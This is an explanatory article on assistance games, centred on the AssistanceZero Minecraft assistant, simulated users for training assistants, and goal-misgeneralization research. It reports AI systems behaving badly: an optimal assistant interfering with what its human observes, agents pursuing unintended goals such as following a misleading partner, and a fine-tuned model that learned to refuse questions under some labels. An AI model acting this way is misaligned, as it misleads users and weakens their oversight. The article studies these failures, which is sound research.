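The blueprint prediction is a simplified form of belief, because it treats every cell separately. In the block game with rows and towers, it could assign probability one half to a block on the right and one half to a block on top, but it could not represent that exactly one of them belongs. The prediction is still enough to work out an action's expected reward, because each action changes only one cell. The search also runs the network again after each imagined human move, which can shift the prediction from "either" to "row".

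### One decision, step by step

Suppose the human has laid three stone blocks in a line, and consider just three of the assistant's options. It can place stone in cell A, which continues the line, or in cell B, where the house might have a doorway, or it can wait. The policy head gives these options probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 (all the probabilities here are invented). The blueprint prediction puts the chance of stone at 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B.

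The search runs a number of simulations. Each one begins by picking the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the policy head's probability for a, N is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, N(a) is the number of those that chose a, and c is a constant, which the researchers set to 1. The second term makes the search more likely to try untested actions, especially those with a high P(a), and it shrinks for each action as the search tries it.

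Say that a simulation picks A. The program calculates the expected reward by averaging over the predicted blueprint:

R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p̂(θ),

where p̂(θ) is the predicted probability of blueprint θ. Nobody has to list 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints to do this sum, because only the probabilities for cell A matter. The stone is right with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1, which gives +0.8. For B the same calculation gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and waiting gives 0.

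Next, the program draws a human action from the human-action head. If the imagined human places stone in cell C, that is evidence about the blueprint, since people mostly put blocks where they belong, so the network's prediction for C rises, say to 0.95. The program scores the human's block with this updated prediction, giving +0.9. It scores the assistant's own block with the prediction from before the human's move, which reduces random variation in the estimate. This is valid because the assistant doesn't know the blueprint, so its action carries no information about it.

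The value head then estimates how many points are still to come from the new situation, say 10, which the discount reduces to 9.5. The simulated result for A is 0.8 + 0.9 + 9.5 = 11.2. If the imagined human acts the same way and the value estimate doesn't change, the result is 10.2 for B and 10.4 for waiting. The program adds each result to the average for the action that led to it, and later simulations go deeper into the tree.

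After 100 simulations, the search might have tried A 94 times, waiting 4 times and B twice. The program raises these counts to the power 1.5 and rescales them into probabilities, which gives A about 99%. In the real program, the search first chooses a type of action, such as placing or breaking, then the cell and material. AssistanceZero used 100 simulations per decision in training but only 20 in tests, roughly as many as a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card can run in real time.

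### Where the true blueprint enters training

During training, the program plays 256 games side by side with the simulated human, stores what happened, and adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from their targets. The loss has five terms:

L = λ₁ · KL(search ‖ policy head) + λ₂ · (value head − actual return)² − λ₃ · log p̂(θ) + λ₄ · KL(prediction now ‖ prediction then) − λ₅ · log p̂(aᴴ),

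averaged over time steps. The λs are weights, and KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match.

The first term trains the policy head to reproduce the search's probabilities, so in the example it would push the probability of A from 0.5 towards 0.99. The second trains the value head on the discounted rewards that the two players later collected. The third, which has a weight of 3, trains the blueprint prediction, and it gets smaller as the network gives the true blueprint a higher probability. The fourth corrects for overfitting. The fifth trains the prediction of the human's next action in the same way as the third trains the blueprint prediction.

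The third term uses the true blueprint directly, as the answer the network should have given. The second depends on the blueprint indirectly, because the program uses it to calculate the actual rewards. The blueprint also affects the fifth term, because the simulated human uses it to choose actions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO directly make well-rewarded actions more likely. AssistanceZero's policy head instead copies a search that scores actions with predicted rewards. The true reward affects the policy indirectly, through the value estimates and blueprint labels that feed the search.

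When a real person plays with the finished assistant, the person can see the blueprint on their screen, but the assistant's program has no access to it. The search still looks for actions with a high reward, now averaged over the network's predictions of the blueprint. If those predictions are confidently wrong, the search will plan efficiently towards the wrong house, and the program will have no internal way to detect the mistake. The assistant can learn about θ only from what the person does, such as breaking a block it has just placed.

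### A predictor that overfitted to recent houses

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the blueprint predictor tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. This is unsurprising, because the program trains on a store of about 262,000 recent time steps, 1,024 from each of the 256 games. A full-length game is longer than 1,024 steps, so the store may hold only a few hundred houses at a time. A network can lower its loss by memorising those houses without learning much about houses in general, and it would then tend to predict a remembered house when given a new one.

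The fourth loss term counters this by penalising the network when its prediction for a moment of play moves away from the one it made when the program first recorded that moment. At that point the network had trained less on the house in question, so its prediction depended more on general patterns. The weight on this term rises from 0 to 30 during training. The assistant built 25.2% of the house when trained with the term and 18.1% when trained without it, and the number of actions the simulated human needed rose from 154 to 167 without the term. Both percentages have margins of error of around five percentage points, and their ranges overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

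This problem arose even though the reward was correct. The labels were the true blueprints and the score was the true edit distance, but the assistant could also meet the training objective by memorising recent houses. The researchers could detect this because they had kept some houses back for testing. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, though, so the results don't show how well the assistant would help someone who wanted a bridge.

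### How much the assistant helped

With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated human took 158 actions and the pair completed 79.8% of the house, compared with 200 actions and 70.8% when the human worked alone. PPO trained for 300 rounds without search, while AssistanceZero trained for 500 rounds with it, so the two methods did not have equal resources. The finished AssistanceZero assistant performs about equally well when its policy head chooses actions without search, so its advantage doesn't depend on searching during play.

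Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a PPO assistant to predict the blueprint, using the same kind of loss. It built 2.8% of the house, while the same version without the prediction task built 7.2%. This fits the idea that an assistant gains little from predicting the blueprint unless it uses the prediction to plan, although the two training methods differ in other ways too.

The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that they trained more like today's language models. For the first, they trained a network to predict a simulated human's actions from recordings of it building 10,000 houses. The recordings left out the blueprint, and the network learned from them much as a code-completion tool learns from existing code. This assistant acted mostly when it gave one next action a high probability. For the second, they continued training the same network on recordings of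 an experienced player helping other people, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and tried 540 combinations of settings to find the best result.

This comparison used a different simulated human that combines imitation with planning. Working alone, the simulated human took 245 actions to complete 90.0% of a house. The prediction-only assistant reduced this to 240 actions and built 2.3% of the house, while the fine-tuned assistant reduced it to 241 and built 2.9%. The AssistanceZero assistant reduced it to 179 actions and built 26.0%.

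The fine-tuned assistant may have lost partly because it had only nine recorded games to learn from. AssistanceZero had no extra human data, since its simulated human came from the same recording sessions, but the assistance game let the researchers turn those few recordings into millions of steps of practice with known answers. A fine-tuned assistant with thousands of recordings to imitate might well do better, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

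### Sixteen people and four ways to build

An assistant trained with a simulated human may perform better with simulated humans than with real ones, so Laidlaw and colleagues also recruited 16 people. Each person built a different house from the test set five times, with its blueprint shown as a transparent overlay in the game. The first build was for practice. In the other four, they worked once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero, and once with an experienced human player who, like the AI assistants, couldn't see the blueprint. None of the assistants, including the human, had seen the houses before.

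People get faster at building a house they have built before, so the researchers balanced the order of the four conditions across participants. They told participants nothing about the three assistants, not even whether they differed.

Participants rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 ± 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.1 ± 0.4 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert (90% confidence intervals). They completed their houses with significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). In their comments, participants praised AssistanceZero's ability to learn from corrections and said the fine-tuned assistant was no help at all.

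This is fairly good evidence that an assistant trained against a program can help real people, but a score of 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale. The paper calls its assistant "nearly as helpful" as the expert in one place and describes a "sizeable gap" between them in another. The second description fits the ratings better. The study is also too small to reveal rare failures.

### The claim about deception

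Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. People can be fooled, so RLHF can reward a response that only looks good. They argue that the assistant in an assistance game has no incentive to deceive, because its score depends on the true reward rather than on anyone's opinion. An assistant that convinced its user that a half-built wall was complete would gain nothing, since the edit distance to the blueprint would not change.

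This is a good argument about one incentive. If the training program computes reward from the true blueprint, the assistant has no ratings to inflate. But the experiments didn't test whether the resulting assistants are less deceptive. In the simulation, both players see every block and the assistant has no way to make claims about its work, so it would be hard to deceive anybody even with a bad training reward. The researchers also didn't train any assistants with RLHF. They explain that RLHF usually treats the model as the only agent, and that for language models it compares single responses. In Minecraft, that would mean asking people whether a step to the left is better than a step up.

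The argument also becomes weaker when the human can't see everything. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study games where both players have only a partial view. They prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human is playing optimally. The interference serves the shared reward rather than cheating the human for the assistant's own benefit. A user might still object to it, and a shared reward evidently doesn't rule it out.

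Whether the deployed assistant would stay honest in a setting where it can mislead its user also depends on what it learned in training, and the Minecraft game gave it almost no opportunity to learn about honesty.

### Reuse and later work

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the Minecraft results by October 2026. The most direct reuse came from Gensyn, a company that builds a network for decentralised machine learning. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* announced an open-source Minecraft assistant that followed the AssistanceZero setup, except that after each session the program trained an updated assistant on a recording of the user's play. The announcement gives no measurements of how much the assistant helped. Gensyn has since stopped maintaining BlockAssist, according to *BlockAssist (Paused)*.

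It's also unclear how much of the method users kept. At least one model that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, is listed as having a behaviour-cloning policy, which imitates recorded actions. If the updated assistants learned mainly by imitation, they were closer to the paper's prediction-only assistant than to AssistanceZero.

The field is small. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists only five outputs, including AssistanceZero. Theoretical work has continued on games that are far simpler in some respects. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, studies how the human's and robot's strategies should fit together, and its running example is a block-building task with two possible target shapes. AssistanceZero holds the simulated human fixed while the assistant learns, so that question doesn't arise.

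Laidlaw and colleagues hope to extend their approach to language models, which would require substantial changes. The players' actions would be chat messages, and θ would describe the user's task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) states that existing solvers for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle conversations and goals in natural language. In Minecraft, the network can assign a probability to each of ten block types in each of 1,100 cells, but no comparable grid exists for everything a person might ask for. The paper proposes a method that needs no such grid and reasons while the assistant is in use. At each turn, the method updates a belief about the user's intent, estimates how much a clarifying question would improve the outcome, and compares that with the value of acting immediately.

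Anca Dragan, one of the researchers behind AssistanceZero, also co-wrote *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a paper on coding assistance that trains language models to increase the user's empowerment, meaning the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. The method needs only existing text, not human ratings or a simulated game that supplies the true goal. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the resulting assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. However, empowerment is a stand-in for what the user wants, whereas the Minecraft training reward was unusual in being computed from the goal itself.

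## The simulated human that supplies the reward during training

In an assistance game, the robot's payoff is the human's reward, but the Minecraft assistant trained for millions of time steps without a real human. One program drew a blueprint from a collection, and another program, the simulated human, tried to build it. In place of a real person, the designers had to supply a distribution of goals, a formula that turns a goal into a reward, and a human model that acts on the goal.

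The goals came indirectly from people, since the blueprints were houses that participants in the CraftAssist study had built. Each blueprint is complete before the game starts and never changes. Many people who build for fun have no such blueprint in mind and design the house as they build, and no value of θ describes them.

The reward formula counts blocks, so a missing door reduces the reward by one point, the same as a missing block in the back wall. If the pair builds a perfect house one cell too far to the left, most people would be happy with it, but the pair loses points for the many blocks in the wrong cells. The formula also has no term for the pleasure of building, so an assistant gets the full reward for finishing a tower even if its user had been looking forward to finishing it.

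The human model affects what the assistant learns to infer from each action. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines one way the model can be wrong, where a person picks from one set of options while the robot assumes they picked from another. Suppose a user builds a wall in plain stone because she hasn't noticed the bricks in the menu. An assistant that assumes she considered every material will conclude that she prefers stone and use it for the other walls too. In the paper's experiments, some mismatches were particularly damaging, and others did no harm on average.

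### Eight simulated humans

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for the Minecraft game. Two of them are reward-based models, which assume that people act more or less optimally. For these, they trained one network with PPO and another with AlphaZero to build houses alone, with the blueprint in view. The PPO network received a bonus for varied behaviour, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it usually picks high-reward actions and picks others less often the worse they are.

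Three more models use behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person will do next. The researchers recorded 18 games in which five people built houses. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player assisted. The network takes in the site, the blueprint and the person's earlier actions, and training raises the probability it gives to the action the person took. One model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all 18. Because 18 games is very little data, the researchers also trained on copies of the games in which they had swapped the materials in both the blueprint and the site.

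A clone's mistakes are known to compound. After a small mistake, the site looks slightly different from anything in the recordings, so the clone's predictions become less reliable and it makes more mistakes. The Minecraft clones predicted single actions well but built much more slowly than people.

The last three models use a method called piKL, which adds search to each of the clones. The tree search is the same kind that AssistanceZero uses, but the clone supplies the initial probability of each action, and the search has access to the true blueprint. The search therefore concentrates on actions that a person might take, and favours those that earn more reward. A constant sets the balance between human likelihood and reward. Real people completed 42% of a house in five minutes. The simulated human completed 60% with the constant at 10 and 36% with it at 50. The researchers chose 30, which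 gave 44%.

The table shows both reward-based models, and the clone and piKL model that learned from all 18 games.

| Builder | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with an assistant | House completed in 5 minutes | House completed in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
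| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. With natural logarithms, 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15%, and 6.85 to about 1 in 940. The PPO model's 12.23 corresponds to about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than guessing at random among the game's 20,000 actions.

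The piKL model predicts people less accurately when they have an assistant, which is the situation it has to simulate. One possible reason is that its search algorithm plans as though the other player will do nothing. A person might leave a wall to the assistant, or place a block early to show where the roof will go. The simulated human does such things only to the extent that the clone learned them from the recordings. It doesn't plan actions in order to teach the assistant, unlike the human in the paperclip example, who made one of each item for that purpose.

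Laidlaw and colleagues trained one AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight human models, then tested every assistant with every model for 100 games per pairing to find out which model produces the best assistant. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero humans did worst, and those trained with piKL humans seemed to do best overall. This may be partly because an assistant gets little practice at interpreting errors when its training partner hardly ever makes them.

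This is useful evidence against assuming that people are rational, but the comparison favors some assistants over others. Six of the eight test partners derive from the same 18 recordings, so an assistant trained with any of those six is tested mostly with partners similar to the one it trained with. The researchers tried only one of the eight assistants with real people, the one trained with the piKL model in the table, so we don't know how an assistant trained with a plain clone would have done with the 16 participants.

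### A reward fixed by instruction

The researchers assigned house blueprints to the 16 participants at random. The five people who supplied the recordings also built randomly selected houses, and when they worked alone they had instructions to be quick and efficient. Both groups wanted the house in the blueprint because somebody had asked them to build it.

Knowing θ exactly let the researchers count how many actions each person needed to finish the same house with different assistants. But the study tested only one of the three stand-ins against reality. Real people replaced the human model, while the goals still came from the collection and the edit distance still defined success. At home, somebody might decide that a wall the assistant has built too high is an improvement, but in the study it counted as a mistake.

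### Mismatched partners in Overcooked

The problem with near-perfect human models had come up before. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps and serve the soup, which earns both of them 20 points. An agent can become very good at this game by training with copies of itself, a method called self-play.

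Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go, but in Go an opponent's mistakes help you. Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to show that a partner's mistakes can hurt you when you cooperate. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that should earn 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it counts on its partner to help reach the best outcome, worth 8 points, but when the partner makes a mistake it gets 1, the worst outcome in the game.

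They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchen layouts. They then trained two models to imitate the players, each on a separate half of the recordings, and used the first for training agents and the second for testing them. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but drastically worse with the test model, and struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. An agent trained by PPO with the first model did much better. It also beat the self-play agents in most layouts when playing with real people, although the advantage was less consistent and only some of the differences were significant.

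However, a poor human model can itself hurt performance. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program the training clone as its model of the human, then paired the program with the test clone. The program sometimes did much worse than a planner that had the right model, because the players got stuck.

More recent work tries to cover many kinds of partner instead of modelling one accurately. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) first trained a network to reproduce the play of a varied population of simulated cooks. A second program then searched this network for partners that exposed the assistant's weaknesses. It selected partners with the largest gap between their score with a copy of themselves and their score with the assistant, because a search for low scores alone would have found cooks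 who do nothing. The assistant trained with the selected partners while the search moved on to new ones.

In a study with 40 people, the resulting assistant scored 38% higher than the previous best method in a kitchen with two possible ingredients. In the other kitchen tested with people, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly. The training partners were made without recordings of people, so variety among them can evidently make up for some of the missing realism.

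Varied training partners may still all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen game where making onion soup is the best strategy for scoring points, but the person dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An assistant whose training partners all played for the game's score ignores what the person is doing and adds onions, making mixed soups that are worth nothing. The paper recommends training with partners who have other preferences, including ones that score badly by the game's rules. In this example, the human model and the reward formula are both wrong, so training with a simulated partner who is better at making onion soup would not help.

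### Language models that play the user

Developers of chat assistants have also begun to train them with simulated users, usually by instructing a language model to play a person who wants something. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how well the results carry over to real people. They trained the same small assistant several times, changing only the simulated user.

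In each conversation, the simulated user has an intent that the assistant doesn't know, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. This intent corresponds to θ. Other language models that can see the intent score the whole conversation, and that score is the training reward. One simulated user was a model instructed to role-play. Another was the same model after further training on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

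The researchers then recruited 283 people, who chose a writing task from a list and compared the replies of two assistants over at least five turns. The first two columns of numbers below are scores out of 100 in simulated conversations. The last column shows how often people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages | Preferred by real people |
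|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but real people liked the result no better than the untrained assistant. They did prefer the assistant trained with the more realistic user, though its win rate was a modest 58%. That assistant also did at least as well with the role-playing user, although it had not trained with that user. According to Suh and colleagues, role-playing models are too cooperative and orderly, while real users leave things out, rephrase confusingly and get annoyed.

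Making the role-playing model more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, a set of difficult tasks from real conversations, the untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the items on the tasks' checklists. Training with the plain role-playing user raised this to 53.6%. Training with a role-playing user given real opening messages and assigned personalities raised it to 57.7%, and training with a user model that had learned from real messages raised it to 61.5%. Using a larger model as the simulated user brought a significant improvement only when that model was trained on real messages. The choice of simulated user made the most difference in creative writing and no significant difference in maths and coding, perhaps because a correct answer in those subjects depends less on who is asking.

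In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users that also rate the assistant. Before each message, the simulator writes a private reaction and a score from 1 to 5, and the score can then serve as the training reward. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example reactions used to train the simulator by guessing what real users had been thinking.

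The researchers compared the simulators' scores with real people's ratings of 909 conversations. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the size of the simulator, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models that were only instructed to act as users. That is an improvement, but a correlation of 0.4 still leaves a lot of room for an assistant to score well with the simulator without pleasing the person.

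Assistants trained with these simulators improved on WildBench from 28.8% to about 41%. But an assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing user reached about 40%, so the realistic simulator contributed little of the gain. Naous and colleagues started every simulated conversation with a real user's first message, which may have made the role-playing user more realistic than the plain version that Suh and colleagues tested. Naous and colleagues did not test the assistants with real users, so it's unclear whether the gains would hold there.

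### When silence looks like approval

Real users often don't say what they think of a reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 84.6% of the follow-up turns in Naous and colleagues' training data as neutral, 14.2% as criticism and 1.3% as praise. A neutral message could be a new question, or it could come from a user who noticed that the answer was incomplete and reworded the request. How often users push back also varies between settings. Naous and colleagues cite an analysis by Baumann and co-authors, which found that people working with coding agents pushed back 44% of the time.

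An assistant trained with a more outspoken simulated human can misread this silence. Suppose a house in Minecraft has ten window openings, and the blueprint either puts glass in all ten (probability 0.4) or leaves all ten open (probability 0.6). The human is busy with the roof and won't fill any openings herself, but the simulated human immediately removes any wrong block the assistant places. We can ignore discounting.

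The assistant's best response is to place one pane and watch what the human does. If the blueprint has glass, the pane earns a point and stays, and the assistant fills the other nine openings for a total of 10 points. If the windows should be open, the pane loses a point, the human removes it and regains the point, and the assistant stops. The average is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. An assistant that could see the blueprint would also average 4, so this policy has zero regret.

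The policy works because a pane that survives is conclusive evidence:

P(glass | pane left alone) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) = 1.

A real user might want open windows but leave the first pane in place because she is working on the roof and means to tidy up later. The assistant becomes certain that she wants glass and fills the other nine openings, for a total of −10 points. If no real user ever removes a pane, and their tastes match the prior, the assistant averages 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 points, whereas doing nothing would score zero. With these users, a pane left in place is no evidence that they want glass. The probability that a user wants glass is still 0.4, so each further pane loses 0.2 points on average.

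If a fraction r of users remove a wrong pane at once and the rest never do, the average is 4 − 6(1 − r). The assistant therefore does more harm than good when fewer than a third of users correct it.

The optimisation worked correctly. The goals had the right probabilities, the reward formula was right for this user, and the assistant was a best response to the simulated human. Every best response to that human fills the windows, so more training would only make the assistant fail more reliably. A badly trained assistant that rarely builds, like the PPO network in the Minecraft experiments, would have harmed the user less.

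The Minecraft participants corrected their assistant, but their task was to complete the blueprint on the screen, so a wrong block meant unfinished work. Somebody building for pleasure may well leave the wrong block in place.

Alternatively, a user who leaves the pane may not mind it. In that case the human model may be fine and the reward formula is wrong, because it deducts a point for the pane anyway. The assistant observes the same untouched pane in both cases.

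## Why a correct reward does not settle which goal is learned

An assistant may learn to pursue something other than what the simulated human wants, even if that human behaves as real people do and the training program scores every action by what that human wants. This is because a reward can distinguish between two policies only if they behave differently somewhere in training.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" usually lead to the same path. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the corner goal is also best for the cheese goal. In a distinguishing maze, some policy that is best for the corner goal scores more than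 a set amount C below the best possible score on the cheese goal.

Losses in rare situations barely change the average return, as with the assistant that ignored waterside houses. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing mazes make up a share α of training. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most α on average, so training that accepts any policy within α of the best will accept it. In use, distinguishing mazes might make up a much larger share β. If the mouse loses more than C on average in those mazes, its overall average loss exceeds βC. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the average loss is at most 0.01 in training and over 0.45 in use. The mouse still runs competently in distinguishing mazes, though to the wrong place, whereas the assistant contributed nothing when houses were by the water.

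This theorem shows that training could accept a corner mouse, not that it will produce one. According to Shah and colleagues, when several networks would score well, the one that training produces depends on random effects, such as the initial weights, and on inductive biases, meaning that the network's structure and the training method make some kinds of solution easier to reach than others.

### How training settles a tie

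Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, worked out what happens to tied policies in a simplified model of training. The model is a mixture of fixed policies. For each input, it picks policy i with probability wᵢ and does what that policy would do. Training can't alter the policies, only their weights, which come from adjustable numbers ηᵢ:

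wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ).

If policy i earns rᵢ on average in training, the whole mixture earns R̄ = Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ. Training by gradient ascent then changes each ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ (rᵢ − R̄).

Their Proposition 2.1 assumes that the policies don't all earn the same reward. Under that assumption, the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one tends to zero. If two policies share the top reward but one starts with more weight, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps growing. This happens because tied policies have the same rᵢ − R̄, but the program multiplies it by wᵢ, so the policy that training already samples more often gets the larger boost.

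For example, suppose policies A and B each earn 1 point in training and C earns nothing. They start with weights of 40%, 20% and 40%. By the time C has fallen to 12%, A has risen to 66% and B to 22%, so the ratio of A to B has grown from 2:1 to 3:1. If A is "go to the corner" and B is "go to the cheese", training has moved the mixture towards the corner even though both policies earn the same reward.

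Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how far this goes, but their equations suggest an answer. The rates above add up to zero, so the sum of the ηs never changes. If one of the best policies starts with more weight than each of the others, it therefore eventually takes all the weight, though the change slows as the inferior policies disappear. The outcome also depends on the update method. Under natural gradient ascent, a variant that rescales each update, tied policies keep their original ratio. The tie is therefore decided by the starting weights and the update method, which are not part of the reward.

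A real network doesn't contain a fixed list of policies, and training changes both what it can do and which behaviour it selects. The proposition therefore describes one mechanism in isolation.

### A language model with two built-in policies

Barzdukas and colleagues then built a language model to fit this description by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small model from Google, on two invented characters' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared once with the label "Distribution: A" and once with "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label.

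The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on label A alone, rewarding each correct answer. The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions were identical under both labels, so difficulty can't explain the drop. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model answered as Bob and stopped answering under label A.

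The reward was correct throughout, since it was never given for a refusal. But neither character answered under both labels, so training could only select the better of two flawed policies that the researchers had put in the model. The experiment shows that training on a correct reward can make behaviour elsewhere much worse. It doesn't show how often ordinary training creates such policies, and the researchers call their construction deliberately simple and artificial. The pattern also held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the two labels. It held again in a version with six labels and twenty characters, each of whom answered under three labels. Training on three of the labels selected the one character who answered under all three, and accuracy on the other three labels fell to zero.

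Another of their experiments contains a real tie. The labels were years, and three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. These policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers then trained the model on questions from 2025. Both the 2025 policy and the 2026 policy answer those correctly, so they earned the same reward, although the 2026 policy is more useful. The 2025 policy rose to 81%, which left at most 19% for the 2026 policy. The ratio between them was therefore at least 4 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data, as the proposition would lead us to expect. A further round of training on questions from 2026 brought the 2026 policy to 96%, but the model still refused every question from 2027.

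### The coin and the misleading partner

The best-known early demonstration, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), needed no built-in policies. Langosco and co-authors trained agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which in training always lay at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, missing the coin. Placing the coin at random more often during training made this failure less likely.

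Shah and colleagues found a case in 2022 that is much closer to assistance. An agent moves around a landscape and has to visit several coloured spheres in an order that the simulation redraws for each episode. The agent doesn't know the order, but a partner does and follows it. The order corresponds to θ, and the partner's movements are evidence about it. Unlike the robot in an assistance game, the agent earns points only for its own visits and can see its past score.

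During training, the partner sometimes vanished partway through an episode, and the agent learned to follow it while it was there and then repeat the order from memory. For the test, the researchers brought in a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order and never vanished. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere, collecting penalties, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random would have. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. The misleading partner did more harm because the agent was so good at following, whereas wandering about or standing still would have lost the agent few points.

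"Visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" led to the same behaviour whenever a partner was present, because every partner in training was reliable. Misleading partners had zero probability, so even an agent with no regret in training could have followed one. The agent received no reward for following as such, but it was also trained to predict the partner's relative position, which may have made the partner an especially prominent feature to learn from.

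The follower resembles the assistant that took a user's silence for approval and glazed ten windows. That assistant had a wrong assumption about its user. The follower, however, could see that it was losing points and carried on. An agent that aimed at the user's goal ought to have changed course, which is a good reason to attribute a different goal to the follower. But an assistance-game robot normally has no access to its score. If it keeps following bad guidance, it could have a wrong goal or a wrong belief about the human, and its behaviour may look the same in both cases.

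Two of the other cases in the same paper bear on assistants. In one, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it in episodes of 25 steps, too short for it to destroy all the monsters. In episodes of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. The agent's own success, rather than an outside change to its surroundings, put it in a situation it hadn't met before. A building assistant that finishes a house sooner than expected could be in the same position.

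In the other case, researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluates an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The ten examples are consistent with asking only for missing information, but also with asking something before every answer. An assistant could likewise learn to ask something before every answer if its user always had something left to explain during training.

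Shah and colleagues designed many of their cases to produce the failure, though not the case with the misleading partner. They point out that these cases therefore don't show how common the failure is in practice.

### One score for each object

These experiments show that a policy can pursue an unintended goal, but they reveal this only after training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal a given training process would produce. Their agents are small neural networks that take a picture of an 8 × 8 maze as input and move one cell at a time. Reaching a certain object, such as a red cross, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each step that doesn't reach it gives a reward of −0.1.

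Brown and Young first trained twelve agents, one on each combination of three object colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in all. They left out blue in the second stage because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways. Each stage lasted 3 million steps and used PPO, the same algorithm that produced the idle Minecraft assistants.

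For the test, the researchers put two objects in each maze, although these agents had only seen one at a time before. They added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

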